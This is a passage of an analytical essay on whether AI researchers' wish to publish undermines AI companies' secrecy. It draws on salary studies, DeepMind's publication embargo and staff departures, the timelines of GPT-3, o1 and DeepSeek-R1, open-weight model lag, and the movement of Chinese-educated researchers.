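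*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) used publication records and American pay data for 42,000 AI researchers to compare people who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved from one university to another. Three years later, those who had gone into industry were writing about 65% fewer papers and earning 63% more. For scientists in general, the pay advantage was only 23%. The gap was much wider among the highest-paid 1% of AI researchers, who in 2021 earned at least $1.9 million in industry and $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars.

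The 63% also reflects companies' demand for scarce skills and the many other differences between company and university jobs, so it doesn't measure what researchers give up in order to publish. Fewer papers don't necessarily mean more secrecy either, because the people who moved to industry also disclosed methods in about six times as many patents. But most of these moves took place when the big companies still let researchers publish fairly freely, so many researchers evidently accepted jobs in which they published much less, even though the companies didn't require it.

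That timing also means that neither study measures how much an AI researcher would want in return for saying nothing about her best work, as a closed developer might require today.

Some evidence suggests that AI researchers give up large sums for reasons other than publishing. In August 2025, Fortune reported a claim by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that his employees were refusing $100 million offers from Meta even though Anthropic wasn't matching them. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story. If it's true, though, his employees gave up money to stay at the more closed company, as Meta had released the weights of its Llama models and Anthropic had released none.

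### Apple opened up, and DeepMind closed

Apple is the usual example of a company that gave in to pressure to let its researchers publish. For years it let its AI researchers publish very little, and people in the field said this was hurting its hiring. In December 2016, its new director of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, announced that they could start publishing, and a first paper came out the same month.

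This fits the argument, but Apple had an easier choice than today's closed developers. It made its money from phones and computers, so publishing a paper about image recognition did little harm to its business, and it could still decide which papers to release. Its competitors for staff were also much more open, so a researcher who disliked Apple's rules in 2016 could go to Google, Facebook or Microsoft and publish there. Today, many of the best-paid alternatives to a closed developer have similar rules.

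In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made research harder to publish, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes part of the original article, which said that DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers under the new policy.

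A six-month delay may give DeepMind most of the benefit of a technique before the paper appears. At the pace RAND cites, the field's ordinary progress over six months is equivalent to about 1.7 times as much compute, which is more than most single techniques provide by Amodei's estimate. The researcher still gets a paper, but a rival has had six more months to publish the idea first and take the credit.

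ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says DeepMind stopped researchers from publishing sensitive information about its Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. DeepMind also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems because it feared seeming hostile. One researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and some people left as a direct result of the rules. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a great deal of research.

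Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack AI systems to make them safer, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) recalls that the lab was by far the best place to do open research when he joined, but says a lot has changed since. The programmer Simon Willison, in a short post also titled *Career Update*, says Carlini left partly out of frustration over publishing his research.

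At least one prominent researcher, Carlini, did what step 3 of the argument predicts, but he went to Anthropic, another closed developer. Someone who wants to publish security research only needs an employer that will let him publish that research, so a closed developer can attract people who care about publishing while keeping its training methods secret.

### Where DeepMind's researchers went

A few resignations can't show whether DeepMind's rules drove away many people. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the movement of skilled staff, gathered public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. According to the results, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for every one who left in the third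 quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it made 49% of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but three years later it made only 18.6% of them.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said this decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The timing fits only loosely, because DeepMind was still hiring 12 people for every departure in spring 2023, after Google had started to delay AI papers early that year. The comparison also covers only two dates three years apart, so the fall could have begun before or after the stricter rules.

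The same data are good evidence against a simple link between secrecy and departures. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, so 39% chose other closed developers. Another 21% went to Meta. Nolan doesn't say where the other 40% went, so some may have moved to universities or open developers, or started companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left and OpenAI hired 5.7, which neither could have done if secrecy were enough to drive researchers away.

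These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. If Anthropic started a year with 100 people, grew by 152 and hired 22 people for each one who left, about seven must have left. With the same seven departures but DeepMind's growth of 27% a year, it would have hired about five people for each one who left. By the same calculation, OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, lost about 21 people for every 100 it started with. These figures are rough because they combine growth over several years with hiring in one year. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI are both closed and seem to have kept their staff at very different rates, so something other than secrecy must explain much of the difference.

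DeepMind's losses in particular fields give the argument only weak support. Its embargo applied to generative AI, and language and multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) were the speciality of 19.2% of the people who left but only 15.6% of those who joined, while the shares of staff specialising in robotics and in machine learning for science grew. But rivals also pay the most to hire language model specialists, which could explain why they left. If DeepMind was hiring two people for each one it lost, about 31 language specialists joined for every 19 who left, so their number was probably rising even as their share of the staff fell.

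### Other reasons to leave

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan why they thought people had left. They mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. None of the reasons in her summary is about publishing.

Google's staff also had reason to be frustrated. According to Fortune (2026), Google's models had fallen behind the best American ones by August, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed release dates in June and July. A researcher who wants to work on the best model might leave for that reason alone.

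DeepMind's turn towards products is harder to separate from its publication rules, because both came from the same decision to put commercial products first. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". ITdaily adds that teams working on Gemini products got more resources than research teams. The taste for science includes both the freedom to choose problems and the freedom to publish, and a company can take away one without the other. Someone who resigned because she could no longer choose her own problems might have left even if DeepMind had let her publish.

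The two best-known departures of 2026 show how hard it is to infer a researcher's motives from a resignation. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, notes that neither Shazeer nor Jumper had publicly explained his move. Shazeer had left Google once before because it was too slow to turn his chatbot into a product, which is nearly the opposite of wanting a purer research lab. Kahn doubts that money was the main reason for either move, since both men were already rich, and he thinks Jumper probably saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. That explanation doesn't require Jumper to care about publishing, though he might.

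LeCun gave more of an explanation when he left Meta. In November 2025 he announced a new company that would continue his research on systems that understand the physical world, with Meta as a partner. Talk of restricting publications was only one of his reasons for leaving. Even if Meta had promised to let him publish everything, it would still have been spending most of its effort on language models, which he considered a dead end. His departure supports the claim that top researchers value control over their work, but it is much weaker evidence that publishing restrictions alone would have made him leave.

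### Findings a company would rather not publish

Some researchers who complain about secrecy do not want to reveal techniques. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), citing a WIRED investigation, reports that he told colleagues the team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other team member also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work about harms such as job losses.

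OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economics work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company should not avoid hard subjects but had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was the one putting AI into the world.

A study of how many jobs AI might replace would not help a competitor train a model, and neither would many of the warnings that employees of AI companies want to give. When Miles Brundage left his job as OpenAI's head of policy research in October 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that DeepMind researchers want their non-disclosure agreements to let them discuss the dangers of AI. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said the dismissals could discourage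 others from raising concerns or working with outside experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

These disputes show that some researchers will leave or risk their jobs over what they can say in public. They are poor evidence that techniques will get out, because a company could let its economists and safety researchers publish unwelcome findings without revealing how it trains its models. Doing so might even help a closed developer protect its techniques, since fewer people who know them would leave. DeepMind's rules seem to have restricted both techniques and unwelcome findings. The six-month embargo protects commercially useful methods, while blocking an unflattering comparison with a rival mainly protects Gemini's reputation.

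Companies can't always publish a safety finding without revealing the technique behind it. A researcher who discovers that a certain training method makes models more likely to deceive people may have to describe the method so that others can check her result. Her employer then has to choose between suppressing the warning and revealing part of the technique.

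## How long AI techniques have stayed secret

Salaries and resignations show how much researchers want to publish, but a determined employer might still keep its techniques secret. One way to test this is to count the months from a company's first use of a technique until outsiders have it.

### What can be timed

The history of a secret technique can include four dates: when a company invents it, when the company releases a product that uses it, when an outsider releases a model that performs as well, and when somebody publishes a method that works. The product's release date is public, but outsiders seldom know when the technique was invented, which may be a year earlier.

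The ability gap is the time from the product's release to the first outside model of equal ability, and the method gap is the time from the release to the first published method. Both gaps understate how long the inventors had the technique to themselves, because they leave out the months before the release.

The ability gap is easier to measure, since anyone can give two models the same test. But its length doesn't prove that a technique leaked or stayed secret. A rival may catch up quickly by finding a different method, spending more on compute, distilling the original model, or training its own model on the test questions. A laboratory that knows the technique may still lag because it doesn't have the chips to use it.

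The method gap is a closer measure of containment, but it ends only when someone publishes. If every rival learned a technique from new employees and kept quiet about it, the gap would stay open even though the technique no longer gave its inventor a lead.

Estimates of how long secrets last also suffer from selection bias, because outsiders mostly learn about the secrets that got out. Suppose a company invents two techniques a month for two years, and one of each pair becomes public after six months and the other after three years. After two years, outsiders know about roughly 18 techniques, all of which stayed secret for six months. They would conclude that secrets last six months, when the true average is 21. Medical researchers have a similar problem when many patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they solve it by counting the survivors as well as the deaths. Outsiders can't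 do the same for an AI company's techniques because they don't know how many are still secret.

### GPT-3: a published method and a two-year wait

OpenAI described GPT-3, then its largest language model, in a paper in May 2020. It sold access to the model but did not release the weights. In 2022, Ben Cottier studied nine language models of that generation for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and his findings describe how the field used to work.

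Developers nearly always published a model's design, its training procedure and the settings they had chosen, but the training code for five of the nine models stayed private, and only one model came with its full dataset. Cottier knew of no model of GPT-3's class whose weights outsiders could get before Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022.

Cottier's explanation, which he called speculation, is that developers disclosed their methods partly to recruit top researchers, who want their work to be credible and reproducible. Bostrom makes a similar argument about hiring.

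Other researchers knew how GPT-3 was made almost immediately, but open-weight models took about two years to match its abilities. AI21 Labs in Israel and Inspur in China built comparable models in 2021, but they also kept the weights private.

In December 2020, EleutherAI, a group made up mostly of part-time volunteers, set out to reproduce GPT-3. Fourteen months later, it released a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Cottier estimated that having OpenAI's training code would have saved the group two months, and that a ready-made dataset would have saved another four weeks. If those savings can be added together, OpenAI's secrecy accounts for about three of the fourteen months. Most of the rest presumably went on engineering that the group would have had to do anyway, with few people and limited computing power. The settings that OpenAI did publish saved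 the group perhaps two weeks.

Withholding the code held back EleutherAI's volunteers more than it held back Meta, the company that could compete with OpenAI. Cottier estimates that seeing the code would have saved Meta about two weeks, because it had more engineers and more experience than EleutherAI. For EleutherAI, his range was one to six months. All of these figures are guesses with wide margins.

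Cottier also forecast, with 70% confidence, that in each following year the top three developers would be more closed, on average, than in 2022, because better models would give them more to lose by publishing. The GPT-4 report supported his forecast within months. If he was right about why developers publish and why they keep secrets, researchers' wish for credible, reproducible work kept them open only while less money was at stake.

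He expected other developers to keep releasing models in reaction to this secrecy for at least five years. He thought it more likely than not that such releases would do much less to spread the technology after that, either because the leaders would be too far ahead to copy or because open developers would have decided that releasing models was too dangerous. Four years later, developers are still releasing strong open-weight models.

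### What OpenAI withheld about o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason through a "chain of thought" before answering. It also included graphs in which accuracy rose steadily with more training and more time spent thinking. o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model.

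OpenAI did not say which algorithm or data it had used to train o1, or what it had rewarded. Apart from a few published examples, it also hid the model's reasoning and showed users only a summary. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. Customers still had to pay for the hidden text, which Willison found frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

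Outsiders started guessing at once how o1 worked. After going through the release materials in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suspected that OpenAI rewarded each step of the reasoning separately and that the finished model used a checker to choose between possible next steps. By the end of 2024, he had changed his mind and, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, took up a simpler explanation, in which all the searching happens within ordinary reinforcement learning and the finished model just generates text. *o1 a technical primer* weighed four hypotheses and also concluded that o1 did not use an explicit search procedure.

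So within about three months, outsiders had a plausible general picture of the method, without any known leak. They still couldn't tell which version was right, but OpenAI had announced that the method worked and that more computing power kept improving it. Knowing this was already valuable to a laboratory with plenty of chips.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released an early version of o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training method together.

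Much of the method was older than o1. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, came from a paper DeepSeek researchers published in early 2024. Other researchers had shown in 2022 that models do better when they write out intermediate steps. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) recall in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on using extra computing at answer time.

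One mathematics problem is enough to show how the algorithm works. The model writes 16 answers to the problem. Leaving aside a second reward for correct layout, a program gives each answer 1 point if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. The standard algorithm needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will do. DeepSeek used the group average instead, which saves memory and computing power.

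*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes applying this to a base model without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write longer answers and to check and revise its own work, much as OpenAI had described o1 doing. The output of this experimental model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples in a more readable style and added further stages of training.

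The reasoning training was also cheap. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that it cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. For a company that already had a good base model, money was therefore a much smaller obstacle than not knowing the technique.

### Did R1 match o1?

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 74.4% for the full o1 and 44.6% for o1's early version. It scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions, slightly below even the early version's 73.3%. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 tests in DeepSeek's own trials.

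The ability gap therefore depends on the choice of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index that puts R1 130 days behind, meaning R1 matched o1's early version on the day R1 was released. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points short, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1 appeared.

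| | GPT-3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2020 | September 2024 |
| First published method that worked | May 2020, from OpenAI | January 2025, from DeepSeek |
| First open-weight model of similar ability | May 2022 | January or May 2025 |
| Method gap | Almost none | 4 months |
| Ability gap | 23 months | 4 to 8.5 months |

OpenAI stayed ahead of open-weight models for much longer after publishing its method for GPT-3 in 2020 than after hiding its method in 2024. GPT-3's lead lasted longer because few organisations then had the money, chips or conviction to build such a model, not because OpenAI published the method. By 2024, many companies were ready to copy any success. How long a lead lasts can therefore depend on factors that have little to do with secrecy.

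### What is still in dispute

David Sacks accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, but Fortune noted that he gave no details of the evidence. If he was right, R1's abilities came partly from copying the outputs of OpenAI's models, and the published recipe may not be enough to reproduce R1.

DeepSeek answered in the version of its paper that Nature published in September 2025. Guo and colleagues write that they trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models during the last phase of training. They concede that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

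One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested to him that the recipe was good enough without them. That matters more here than what DeepSeek did, because a recipe that works for others has become public knowledge wherever it came from. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw reasoning, so a company that bought access could have copied its answers and summaries but generally not its full chains of thought.

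None of this shows how OpenAI trained o1. Its method may be better than DeepSeek's, or nearly the same. There is also no public sign that anyone at OpenAI leaked its method. A working method became public because DeepSeek developed one and wanted to publish it. DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", as another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News.

DeepSeek's decision to publish also made it possible to measure how long OpenAI's technique stayed secret. If DeepSeek had sold access to R1 without describing how it was trained, outsiders would have seen two companies with reasoning models and no published method, and OpenAI would have appeared to have kept its secret.

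### Secrets that lasted more than a year

OpenAI's reasoning technique stayed secret for more than a year if the count starts before o1's release. Buck counts ten months from November 2023, when an OpenAI project called Q* already existed, to the release of o1. News of the project got out, but OpenAI kept its method secret. DeepSeek published a working recipe four months after o1's release, which brings the total to about 14 months. This assumes that Q* led to o1, which outsiders believe largely because of press reports and rumours. If it did, the real figure is probably higher, since OpenAI must have started the project before news of it got out.

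OpenAI's exact recipe for o1 seems to have stayed secret even longer. In 2026, Buck wrote that he still wished he knew more about how companies train their reasoning models. But rivals now have their own reasoning models, so whatever remains secret about o1 must be less valuable than it was in 2024.

Recipes for training data are more likely to have stayed secret. A data recipe covers what data a developer collects, how it filters the data and in what proportions it mixes them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included its data recipe. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 but did not publish the data. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay warns in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that people who adopt an open-weight model "might not know what's in there".

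Even open developers, which restrict researchers' sharing the least, routinely keep something valuable back. This counts against the argument that researchers' wish to share defeats secrecy. These developers may have legal as well as commercial reasons, since some of the data may be under copyright. It is hard to say how long any single recipe has stayed private, because developers presumably revise their recipes for each new model. Competitors who hire the right engineers may also know a good deal about these recipes already.

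Knowledge of what doesn't work is even harder for outsiders to detect. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders did that scaling up training by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not by itself produce massive gains. Knowing this can save a company a great deal of money. An abandoned experiment leaves no trace in a product, so outsiders have nothing to test or reverse-engineer and may never find out that there was a secret.

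Even positive results can remain unknown to outsiders. Outsiders don't know how long OpenAI and Anthropic had known the Chinchilla result when DeepMind published it, and they would have had no reason to ask if DeepMind had kept it secret too. British intelligence kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for more than twenty years, and the public learned the date only when the government chose to reveal it.

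Finished models are easier to date than techniques. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would mean it released Fable 114 days later. Buck thinks competition has forced companies to release their models sooner. Earlier release shortens the time in which only insiders know what a new technique can do, even if the company guards the technique as closely as before.

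### How far open-weight models trail

Nobody can measure how long most individual techniques stayed secret, so people often use the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as a substitute. That lag is an average gap in ability across many releases.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Between January and May 2026, the best closed model that the best open-weight model could match was four months old on average. Epoch AI uses a generous rule that counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the closed one, the lag is six months.

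For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Under the strict rule, K2.6 had still not caught up, but the difference could easily be due to chance because both scores have margins of error several points wide.

Mozilla found a similar lag, 4.4 months, by comparing the length of tasks that open-weight and closed models can complete. Raschka found that several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out. As of 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched what Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had achieved 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and another 29 days had passed since then. An open-weight model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, whereas Epoch AI's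 average also includes the weeks before the next release.

The estimated lag depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of dates. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and estimates a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch AI acknowledges the same problem and suggests that open developers may tune their models harder for public tests.

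It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and time how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. They took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months for o1 and 4.8 months for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, roughly halving each time. These are only three data points, and they depend on a judgement about which model began each era. If the last era starts with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead, its lag is six months.

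Epoch AI's results point slightly the other way, since its four-month lag is up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The two findings are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match a given model, while Epoch AI measures how far they are behind the current leader. Followers can match any given model faster than before and still be no closer to the leader, because OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first era.

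### Why a short lag doesn't mean that secrets leak

A rough calculation from Epoch AI's data shows that closed developers may be able to keep some things secret even if the lag is only a few months.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months later and scored 148.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. At the rate of progress that RAND cites, ordinary improvement over 5.7 months would cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of only 1.6. That leaves a factor of about seven unexplained, or about six at the faster rate Amodei suggests.

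Leaked techniques could account for some of that factor, but so could distillation, better data, tuning for the tests or Moonshot's own inventions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives some reason to think the inventions matter. It argues that laboratories short of computing power have more incentive to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, since they lose less than a leader would if a training run fails. It also notes that some innovations, including the transformer, bring bigger gains at larger scale, so a technique leaked from a leader may be worth less to a small laboratory.

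Amazon's position is hard to explain if leaks are the main cause. Its Ergo model, released on 1 December, is the best American open-weight model, but by Raschka's measure it was 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro. Amazon does not lack money, and it can recruit from the same American companies whose secrets are supposed to be leaking. Being close to the people who know those secrets has not been enough for it to catch up, though it may also have started later, tried less hard or avoided distillation.

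The lag can also understate closed developers' lead, because it starts when they release a model. If a developer finished a model 114 days before releasing it, and an open-weight model matched it 93 days after the release, the developer had that ability to itself for nearly seven months. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes don't release their most capable models, and the comparison leaves those out.

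The lag is a better guide to how long a technique stays profitable than to how long it stays secret. When an open-weight model does the same work for less money, customers have less reason to pay for the closed one, even if nobody ever learns how it was built. But test scores alone don't show how long a technique will stay profitable. Kimi K3 may have scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it.

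## Whether the argument holds across national borders

Most of the open-weight models that follow closely behind the American leaders come from China. That is encouraging for anyone who thinks researchers' wish to share will defeat secrecy even between rival countries. But this view combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Published work crosses borders freely.
- People carry unpublished knowledge across borders.
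- Researchers' wish to share is stronger than their national loyalty and their fear of the law.

### What Chinese laboratories publish

The most cited research paper of this century, by the journal Nature's count, describes ResNet, a way of building very deep neural networks. Kaiming He and his colleagues wrote it at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Nearly every generative AI model now uses the paper's main idea, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma of the think tank Carnegie China. Kaiming He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

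Governments pay AI much more attention than they did when the ResNet paper came out in 2015, but published techniques still cross borders quickly. In December 2024, the American researcher Keller Jordan, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a blog post about Muon, a new procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. Two months later, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a paper from the Beijing company Moonshot, explained how to make Muon work for large models and reported that it needed about half as much compute as the usual procedure. By July 2025, Moonshot had used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, and had published the modification, so American researchers could use it too.

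*Openness Made All of This Possible*, a July 2026 statement from the Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, says that "Open collaboration has never checked passports". Its hypothetical example is a technique that researchers publish in Beijing and that others refine in Boston and use in Bangalore within weeks. Muon took longer, but otherwise fits the description well.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the base model for R1. It gives the model's size (671 billion parameters, with 37 billion used for each token), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time (about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips). It also explains how DeepSeek saved memory by training at lower numerical precision and kept the chips busy while they exchanged data, and it includes suggestions for chip makers. OpenAI withheld nearly all such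 information about GPT-4.

In the first version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek also described two failed approaches: rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, and searching through possible next steps, as some game-playing programs do. DeepSeek could easily have kept these failures secret and didn't need to publish them to attract customers, so disclosing them is better evidence of a real wish to share than releasing a model is.

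### What Chinese laboratories keep back

Some Chinese developers are less open than DeepSeek and Moonshot. In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it didn't release the weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had already kept the weights of earlier Max models private while releasing smaller models. ByteDance has published many papers, but it generally sells access to its main Doubao models without releasing their weights.

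To test the argument, we need a Chinese developer whose managers want to keep something valuable from outsiders, and Alibaba comes closer to that than DeepSeek. Its researchers' wish to share evidently didn't force it to release its best model, and it could still build one that it considered competitive. But a company can withhold a model's weights without keeping its techniques secret, so Alibaba could satisfy many of its researchers by letting them publish papers about their methods while it sold access to the model.

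The Chinese government may also want more secrecy. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Analysts on the Trivium China Podcast thought these talks could change how Chinese companies release weights. Techniques cross borders easily once they are published, but a company or a government can prevent publication.

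### Where the researchers are

Papers leave out much of what a good engineer knows, so where people work also matters. Ma and his colleague Binyi Yang studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports their results, and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares in each country to one decimal place. Ma and Yang define a researcher's origin as the country where the researcher earned their first degree.

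| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top researchers working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Share working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma says that China now has a "formidable" AI industry, which makes it easier for graduates to find good jobs at home, and that tighter visa rules make it harder for them to study in the United States.

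The figures probably exaggerate America's decline, because they count only people who publish. If Google moves a researcher from open research to a secret project, she may disappear from the NeurIPS data even though she still works there. Google was the top institution in the 2022 study, and Peking University had replaced it by 2025. DeepMind tightened its publication rules between those dates, though Chinese universities were also growing fast. Nobody can tell from these data how many of the best researchers now work in secret, but most of those who do are probably in the United States.

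### What 30 to 1 means

The New York Times reported the last line of the table in October 2026. The Straits Times' reprint, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025, only one "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes a "reverse move from the United States to China". A reader could easily conclude that 30 researchers moved to the United States in 2025 for every one who moved to China.

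Carnegie's ratio compares the number of people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with the number with American first degrees who work in China. Some of them may have moved twenty years ago. Carnegie also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China "in 2025", but these figures too compare where people work with where they studied, however long ago they moved. Of the 10,280 people in the study, 34.2%, or about 3,500, worked in the United States, and 13%, or about 1,300, had first degrees from there. The difference is roughly the net gain Carnegie reports for the United States.

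The sample must also include very few American-educated researchers in China. About 57% of the sample, or 5,900 people, had Chinese first degrees, and 31% of those worked outside China. Even if all 1,800 of them were in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 would mean only about 60 American-educated researchers in China. The 2022 study used a much smaller sample, so the fall from 46 to 30 could depend on a few people.

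The ratio leaves out people who worked at American companies and then returned to China, the most important group for anyone worried about techniques reaching China. Suppose a researcher took a first degree in Beijing, worked at an American company for five years and then went home. Her origin and workplace are both Chinese, so Carnegie would count her among the 69% who work in China, along with people who never left. She is much more likely than they are to know an American company's techniques, but neither figure shows how many people like her there are.

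### People who go back

A smaller study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), followed 100 researchers who had first degrees from China, had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and were then studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

Ten in six years is about 1.7% a year. That looks low, but a secret needs only one carrier. The Economist found that 15% of the people who contributed to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网. If the same share of the people who know a technique were educated in China, and they left at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, the chance that at least one would take it to China would depend heavily on how many people knew it:

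| People who know the technique | Number educated in China | Chance that one or more moves to China within a year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 10% | 27% |
| 200 | 30 | 41% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 93% | Over 99% |

These figures are rough. The 100 researchers included many academics, and employees of a closed developer may stay longer because of their pay and shares. But Chinese companies now offer much better jobs than they did in 2019, and the calculation ignores everyone without a Chinese degree. Still, it supports Aschenbrenner's view that a company can hope to protect details that a few dozen people know, but not a general idea that a thousand people know.

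A move also doesn't guarantee that a technique will spread. Five of the ten who left became professors, and not everyone who joined a company would have known anything secret. But the group was influential. Two founded start-ups, and two took senior jobs in AI at large technology companies.

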